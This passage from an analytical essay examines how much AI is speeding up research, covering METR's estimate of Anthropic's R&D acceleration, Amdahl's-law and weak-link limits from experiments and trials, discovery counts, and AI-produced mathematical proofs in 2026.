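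The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went. If Claude had done that part instantly and helped with nothing else, the same staff would have finished about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from help with the remaining tasks, or from research that nobody would otherwise have had time to do.

The best measurement of overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

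This estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

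| Measurement | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of test code by the newest model | From 3 times to 52 times | May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as much | Mid-2026, compared with 2021–2025 |
| Research and development work led by Claude | From under 1% to 26% | February to August 2026 |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 2 times as fast | The year from October 2025, compared with the 19 months before |

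The overall pace rose much less than the figures for individual tasks because a project also needs things that faster coding doesn't provide.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

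Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand the computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. He uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and computing power both double, but rises by 46% if only labour does. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about three and a half. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

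The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computers for research because AI had improved, then AI indirectly caused the computers' contribution too. But computers cost money and take time to install, so a loop that needs more of them can't run as fast as one that only improves software.

Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, though it had become less confident in that judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

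### Whether the acceleration will compound

A doubling of the pace could be the early part of a runaway, but the acceleration could also stop there. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) observes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that progress is several months ahead of "AI 2027", a well-known scenario of runaway AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

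The extrapolation mixes two kinds of acceleration. Some of the recent speedup came from AI taking over tasks from people, which can't add further speedup once AI does all of them. Further acceleration then depends on r, which can't be inferred from the doubling at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues thought in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

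The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to be powerful because of AI's recent results in mathematics. AI systems solve well-defined problems by trying persistently and connecting ideas from different fields. Mathematicians care less about such answers than about new concepts, but Patel argues that AI companies care more about finding a method that trains a better model than about understanding why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that people could have invented it two years earlier, because the main ideas already existed.

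On this basis, Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

He is probably right that AI research suits these systems better than most sciences do. But a computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may take many chips. The transformer example also supports a weaker claim than he needs. If AI found every such idea two years earlier than people would have, progress would move forward by two years and then continue at its old rate. To make progress several times faster for long, AI would need a large supply of untried ideas that are within reach.

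### From better AI to other inventions

Faster progress in AI software adds to a list of basic innovations only indirectly, by increasing the research effort available to other fields, and r determines how quickly that effort grows. If λ is 0.5, one basic innovation an hour would take nearly ten million times today's research effort, or about 23 doublings. Suppose AI researchers already match the world's human researchers, the first doubling takes a month, and all the extra labour goes into ordinary science once the doublings are complete. The 23 doublings then take less than three months if r is 3, almost two years if r is 1, and more than two centuries if r is 0.7.

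Even in the fastest case, AI supplies only the thinking that research requires. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, most of which a computer can check, whereas a biologist often has to wait for slow and noisy results. Chan and colleagues allow that even AI superior to people in every field might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, specialized supplies and regulatory approval take time. Anthropic, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, also concedes that an AI that redesigns itself still can't find out what decades of taking a drug does until people have taken it for that long.

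## Experiments, computing power and other steps that thinking cannot hurry

If part of a project takes a fixed amount of time, speeding up the rest can help only so much. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to computers with many processors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to research with AI. Let f be the share of a project's original time that nobody can shorten, and suppose everything else becomes N times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

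1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)

If a fraction f of a project's time is fixed and the rest becomes N times faster, the project can never speed up by more than a factor of 1/f, however large N becomes. If a tenth of the time is fixed, making the rest 100 times faster speeds up the project about ninefold, close to the limit of ten.

Hourly basic innovations would require an acceleration factor of about 3,100, and f would have to be below about 0.03% to reach that through speed alone. A project that now takes ten years could have little more than a day in total for growing cells, waiting for deliveries, testing prototypes and everything else that thinking can't shorten.

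Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a given result can arrive, but it does not limit the rate of invention. Liang notes that extra capacity can also be used to do more work in the same time, as Gustafson's law describes.

### How much faster a new drug could arrive

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical trial and approval times for drugs that reached the market in 2011–2020. Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II trials, which look for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the larger phase III trials took 3.3. Regulatory approval took another 1.3 years, for a total of 10.5 years.

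Before that, finding a drug worth testing usually takes at least five or six years, according to Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* One company reported that, with AI, it took 18 months to find one for a disease that scars the lungs. The table assumes that the search normally takes six years.

| What changes | Total time, years | Speedup |
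|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 | 1 |
| The search takes 18 months | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| The search takes no time | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| The search and the regulatory review take no time | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| The search takes no time, and trials and review together take one year | 1.0 | 16.5 |

An AI that could identify the right molecule instantly would therefore deliver the drug only 1.6 times as fast, and shortening the trials would help far more.

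The time needed to test a drug in people varies a good deal. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, examined 340 drugs that American regulators approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from the start of human testing to approval was 8.3 years for ordinary drugs and 7.0 years for drugs in expedited programmes. These programmes favour promising drugs for serious diseases, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Clinical development of the cancer drug adagrasib took only 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

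The length of a clinical study also depends on the disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* puts the average for a single study at 3.9 years for cancer and immune-system drugs and 1.1 years for drugs that treat the eyes and ears.

### What different fields wait for

In mathematics and software, researchers mostly wait for computers. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that an automated system called the AI Scientist explored about 50 ideas in computer science in 12 hours. Research on the largest AI models is slower, because a single training run can take months.

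Chemists and materials scientists have to wait for laboratory work. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. It averaged one experiment every 17 minutes, about 40 times the rate of a chemist who needs half a day for each. But if all 16 sample places were always full, each experiment still took about four and a half hours. Most of the gain came from running many experiments at once, day and night.

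Biologists wait for living things to grow. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who now runs Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that experiments on cells can take days or weeks and experiments on animals can take months. Studies of long-term effects in people can take decades.

Particle physicists may have to wait for a new machine. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and protons first circulated in it in September 2008. Amodei points out that physicists have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

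These waits matter most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The table shows how long 100 successive rounds would take if thinking took no time. The times for cells and animals are examples from Amodei's ranges.

| Field | Main wait | One round | 100 successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Computing | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Chemistry and materials | Laboratory work | 4.5 hours | 19 days |
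| Cell biology | Growth of cells | 1 week | 2 years |
| Animal research | Growth, disease and ageing | 3 months | 25 years |
| Medicine | Trials and approval | 8 years | 800 years |
| Large physics | Construction | 14 years | 1,400 years |

Nobody would need 100 colliders, but fields differ enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up the most, and particle physics and drug development to speed up less. Lists of basic innovations consist mainly of things that people had to build or test, such as locomotives, fibres and drugs, so even a large number of new theorems would barely change these lists at first.

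Some delays in research come from institutions rather than nature. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes legal agreements between universities and approvals for protected genetic data that take many months, and revisions for peer review that can take years. AI might eventually do some of this work, but only if institutions allow it.

People also slow research down when they have to direct and check what AI does. In Liang's model, as long as some decisions need a person, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision but doesn't change this proportion. One reason is that small errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Liang assumes that the AI doesn't learn during a task, and says that such learning is the most likely reason the model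 would fail. Automatic checking also helps a great deal, which is another advantage for mathematics and software.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speedup in biology

Amodei imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asked what would still hold research back, and listed five factors:

- **Speed of the outside world:** cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond.
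- **Data:** without the right measurements, extra intelligence may not help.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints:** laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- **Physical laws:** for example, nothing travels faster than light.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might, for instance, invent a cell test that replaces an animal experiment. The delays would therefore be most severe at first.

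His estimate for biology starts with a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, that let scientists measure or alter living things in new ways. He guesses that about one appears each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with enough talented researchers the rate could rise at least tenfold, to about one every five weeks, so biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

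Amodei has two main reasons for thinking that a lack of intelligence holds back these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.

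CRISPR is a good example of slow thinking holding up biology, although missed connections are much easier to see afterwards. The example supports a lasting tenfold increase only if many similar discoveries remain to be made. Amodei believes there are hundreds. If there were 300, making ten a year would use them up in thirty years.

He is much more doubtful about a hundredfold speedup because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. But he doesn't treat a tenfold speedup as a firm ceiling. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. A thousand years in ten and a hundred years in one both imply an acceleration factor of 100, but ten years leave time for the early experiments to finish and for later ones to build on them. He is therefore arguing mainly that some delay is unavoidable, after which discovery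 could become very fast. His most optimistic figure, 1,000 years in five, is an acceleration factor of 200, far below the 3,100 needed for one basic innovation an hour.

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* agrees that Amodei's forecast would require much faster experiments and better data. His later statements are mostly about when such AI will arrive. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his 2024 definition of it, and in February 2026 he said he was 90% confident of having it within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. The same month, OpenAI's Kevin Weil spoke of doing the next 25 years of science in five, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*. That would be a fivefold speedup, half of Amodei's figure for biology.

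### The economists' weak links

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law that uses shares of spending instead of shares of time. They call tasks weak links when a shortage of any one of them holds back the whole. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that total output then rises by a factor of

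(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is near zero, extra output from the automated tasks is almost useless. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s), which is Amdahl's law.

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines that are infinitely productive at all the thinking work people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by just under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it rises by half, and with σ at 0.75 it more than triples. The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely.

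Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to research. He also assumes that researchers can spend the money they save on the remaining tasks, which squares the gain when σ is 0.5. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. The table shows the most that progress could speed up if machines were infinitely good at every task they did.

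| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Maximum speedup of research |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials now contribute | 1.44 |
| Everything machines and materials now contribute | 2.25 |
| That, plus 25% of what human researchers do | 4 |
| That, plus 90% of what human researchers do | 225 |

By the same formula, a maximum of 3,100 would require AI to take over more than 97% of what human researchers do. The last three rows favor AI because they are calculated as if microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings also became infinitely productive. The formula also measures progress per dollar, so it doesn't show how long any one result takes.

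Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of fields whose median estimate implies a σ of about 0.5. But that study compared the contributions of people in teams, and machines might combine differently. He also notes that a computer can solve in a minute a statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't advanced anywhere near that much faster. This is good evidence that one powerful tool won't transform a field by itself. It is much weaker evidence about AI that takes over nearly every task, a case in which his own formula allows enormous gains.

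Historical evidence supports this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". Halving its estimate of the rate of automation almost eliminates the measured advantage of machines over people, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

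They also simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and, in the simulation, becomes infinite around 2060. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes this conclusion as persuasive.

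Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario. The forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which the weak-links formula can't be used to determine.

### Ways around the slow steps

Laboratories can run more experiments in parallel. A laboratory with 1,000 materials to test needs 100 rounds if it tests ten at a time, but only one if it tests them all at once. Parallel work can therefore shorten the time to a result as well as raise the rate of experiments, if researchers don't need one result before choosing the next experiment. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent enough for scientists to pursue them in parallel.

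Simulation can replace some experiments. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports a strong correlation, in nearly every discipline, between using AI together with supercomputers and producing research that is both novel and influential. But access to supercomputers is concentrated in elite institutions and a few countries, so money and talent may explain part of the correlation. Good simulations also need good data. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Benjamin Jones says AlphaFold hasn't sped up drug design much overall, because predicting a protein's shape is only one step.

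Choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed and make each one more informative. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need large trials to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But a pandemic also brings urgent funding and enough infections to measure a vaccine's effect quickly.

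A drug against ageing would be much harder to test, since its main effect might take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that researchers will find biological markers that reveal ageing sooner. Such markers would help a lot, but researchers would still have to confirm that changing them makes people live longer.

Robots can also do the laboratory work. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast, and that future systems could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and mental tasks up to 100 times faster. With those maximum speedups, a project that splits its time equally between physical and mental tasks would go 40 times faster. But if a tenth of its time cannot be shortened and the rest is split equally, it would go only about eight times faster.

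It is often unclear how much of the time is fixed. In one protein-engineering project in their review, an automated system took six months, including shipping delays, for work that normally takes six to twelve. Its developers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, most of the six months was avoidable waiting.

Robots can also keep a laboratory running day and night, all week, which is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week. In July 2026, Semafor predicted that humanoid robots would take over tasks such as handling mice and slicing tissue, so that every laboratory could work around the clock. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes laboratories using AI agents between experiments, for the analysis and coordination that can stretch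 a study into years.

Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who were more cautious. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but thought large gains in writing and publishing papers were plausible. All eight expected the scientific community's slowness to adopt new tools to be a critical obstacle. Eight is a small sample, and AI has improved considerably since the interviews in 2025.

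Finally, people can build more laboratories and cheaper instruments. The first human genome cost roughly $3 billion, and one now costs a few hundred dollars, about ten million times less, according to an OpenAI paper. So a very slow and expensive step can become almost trivial. Yet drugs approved between 2015 and 2022, long after most of that fall in cost, still typically took seven or eight years to get through trials and review. Large facilities are harder to build in large numbers. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) gives the examples of ten-billion-dollar telescopes and factories that companies must build just to test an idea at full scale.

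### From an invention to its effects

Even a finished invention changes little until many people use it. Silverberg reports that he and Lehnert found essentially no correlation between innovation and productivity growth in the same period, but that innovation was an excellent predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later. In their model, the influence ran only from innovation to the economy.

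Silverberg attributes the lag to how new technologies spread. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual users have the technology, and slow again near the end. An innovation adds most to growth around the halfway point, which may come decades after its launch. Transport and energy systems often take about 50 years to spread, though other technologies can spread much faster. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1991 that computers, like electricity, would take many years to raise productivity, and growth picked up later in the 1990s.

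Inventions in Haustein and Neuwirth's list took about 30 years to reach the market. Adding the 20 to 30 years between an innovation's arrival on the market and its main effect on productivity suggests that the whole process has typically taken 50 to 60 years. If AI suddenly multiplied the number of basic innovations reaching the market in 2030, the second of these lags would put the largest gains in productivity growth between 2050 and 2060.

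AI could shorten this lag by helping firms redesign products and retrain staff, but EIG expects new ideas to still face barriers to implementation. The lag will probably differ between fields, as delays in research do. Amodei notes that drugs are slow to develop but usually reach patients once regulators approve them. A new kind of power station may be quick to design, but the electricity supply changes only as companies build new stations and retire old ones.

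## What AI has done to the rate of discovery so far

Because these lags are so long, lists of basic innovations can't yet show what AI has done to the rate of invention. Researchers have instead counted results that AI can affect within months, such as software flaws found, papers written and mathematical problems solved.

### Counting discoveries

The broadest collection of such counts is *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), which METR published in August 2026. Cunningham and Rush plotted every series they could find and looked for a steeper slope after January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whether or not AI had contributed to it. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) had risen sharply, mathematical results had risen somewhat, and optimizations, such as faster algorithms, showed no clear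 change.

The table shows four of the vulnerability series. The fourth column extends each 2026 count to a full year and compares it with 2025.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate (2025 = 1) | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 11% |
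| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 1% |

The largest factors are the least precise because they come from the smallest counts. Also, only a small share of the security flaws found at Firefox and Microsoft are credited to AI. Some people may have used AI to find flaws without mentioning it, but companies may also have searched harder with ordinary methods because they feared attackers who had AI.

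Discoveries of serious flaws seem to have increased less than discoveries of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose 45%. Attackers may take months to exploit a new flaw, so this gap could still narrow. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

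Mathematical progress is harder to count. In July 2026, mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to arXiv, a public server for new research, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But not every paper contains a discovery, so Cunningham and Rush also checked fixed lists of open problems. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 since 2018, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By August 2026, two more had been solved, along with half of a third. AI was involved in one of the two and in the half. Even if the half counts as a whole, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in eight months at the old rate, so this is weak evidence of a change.

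The longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős shows a clearer acceleration. However, the dates of its solutions are unreliable, and Cunningham and Rush couldn't explain the part of the increase that came in 2024.

The optimization series look much the same as before. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change for which a language model is credited made it 0.6% faster. People found every improvement in the best theoretical limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because in January 2026 a research team using a simple model had beaten the best known answers to all five optimization problems it tried. AI companies may be keeping their most valuable algorithms secret, or people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on optimization.

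The collection has other limits. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that some errors remain. Series of this kind favour fields where a single number measures success, so they leave out most of biology and chemistry. The collection also predates the autumn's mathematical results.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) examined about twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers, and found even less change in ordinary research. The number of papers about AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had grown only slightly faster than before. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems.

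Established authors had their names on more papers, but the increase largely disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two people who used to write two papers each alone now write four together, each person's count doubles but the total number of papers stays the same.

Brand also had a language model check 4,800 proofs for errors. If mathematicians were using AI to review their work, the errors a model can catch should have become rarer. If anything, they were slightly more common in 2025, and some were simple algebra mistakes. This suggests that many researchers had not yet adopted the tools. But much of Brand's evidence ends in 2025, before the number of combinatorics papers doubled.

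### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented result of the autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

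On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a blowup can happen. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster, while the total energy stays finite.

The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can blow up. OpenAI gave different versions to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The search went as follows:

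1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. One of the easier problems was whether the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
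4. It used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 finished the proof.
6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

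The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problem, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and moved computing power to it. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

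The agents also built on a method that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The method combines an infinite series of flows, none of which blows up by itself, into one that does. By 2023 they had used it to prove a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine describes making the force smooth as the remaining hurdle.

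Dividing the time since 2023 by 88 hours gives an acceleration factor of about 300. Using the full 90 years gives about 9,000, but the method did not exist for most of that period, and Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes could blow up. The lower factor still compares a handful of mathematicians with 10,000 agents, so it measures how much sooner one answer arrived, not how much more mathematics each unit of research effort produced.

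### Who deserves the credit

Another team, made up of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, had spent about a year applying the Spanish method with the help of AI models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved a blowup in the Euler equations. Unlike OpenAI's Euler result, theirs included an outside force. They announced their work about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own.

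Rumours of their progress had prompted OpenAI's effort. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have accessed work he had done using the company's models. OpenAI denied that anyone had seen the pair's work before its release or used their data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It recognized their priority on the forced Euler problem. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage the field, as reported in The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

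The overlap also affects estimates of how much AI sped up this discovery. Buckmaster and Alpöge said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. They might well have solved the full problem within months, in which case OpenAI brought the result forward by months rather than decades. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were using AI too, so AI as a whole may have saved much more time than OpenAI's agents did.

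### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes search used a very different procedure.

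Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved.

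Some of the problems were famous. One paper proved that the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is very hard to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of that conjecture for years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

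Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, that needs fewer than the n log n steps long thought necessary for n data points. Aaronson gives the new time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, the smaller exponent saves less than one step in a trillion. A breakthrough in the theory of algorithms may therefore not show up in a data series that measures practical speed.

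He still expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. But when he wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

### From a batch to a rate

OpenAI announced ten results in August, two in September and 372 on a single day in October, but it chose when to announce them, and the work was probably much steadier. The company started training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. If the same model produced the October results, it took at most 39 days, or at least nine results a day.

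That rate would be hard to sustain, because the model was working through a backlog of problems that mathematicians had collected over decades. A model can try them all and quickly solve the ones it is capable of solving, but further attempts by the same model would presumably solve fewer. If each new model solved a tenth of the remaining problems, ten models would solve about 65% of the original list, with each solving fewer than the one before. The long-run rate depends on how often better models appear and how quickly people pose new problems.

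The results are not independent either. One major proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other results in the same release. A Poisson model would therefore understate the uncertainty in a batch like this.

The number of failures matters too. For the August results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI chose problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many others it had tried without success. The October release was more informative because it allowed a success rate to be calculated. The rate was 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%, and falls to 6% if only full solutions count. It applies only to the kind of problem OpenAI selected. Epoch AI's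 *About FrontierMath* proposes a fixed set of open problems, graded by importance, as a "denominator" for future results.

Three more major results followed. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December by constructing unusual versions of the four-dimensional sphere.

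The Lean community finished checking the Riemann proof within two days, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Few other sciences can confirm a major result so quickly.

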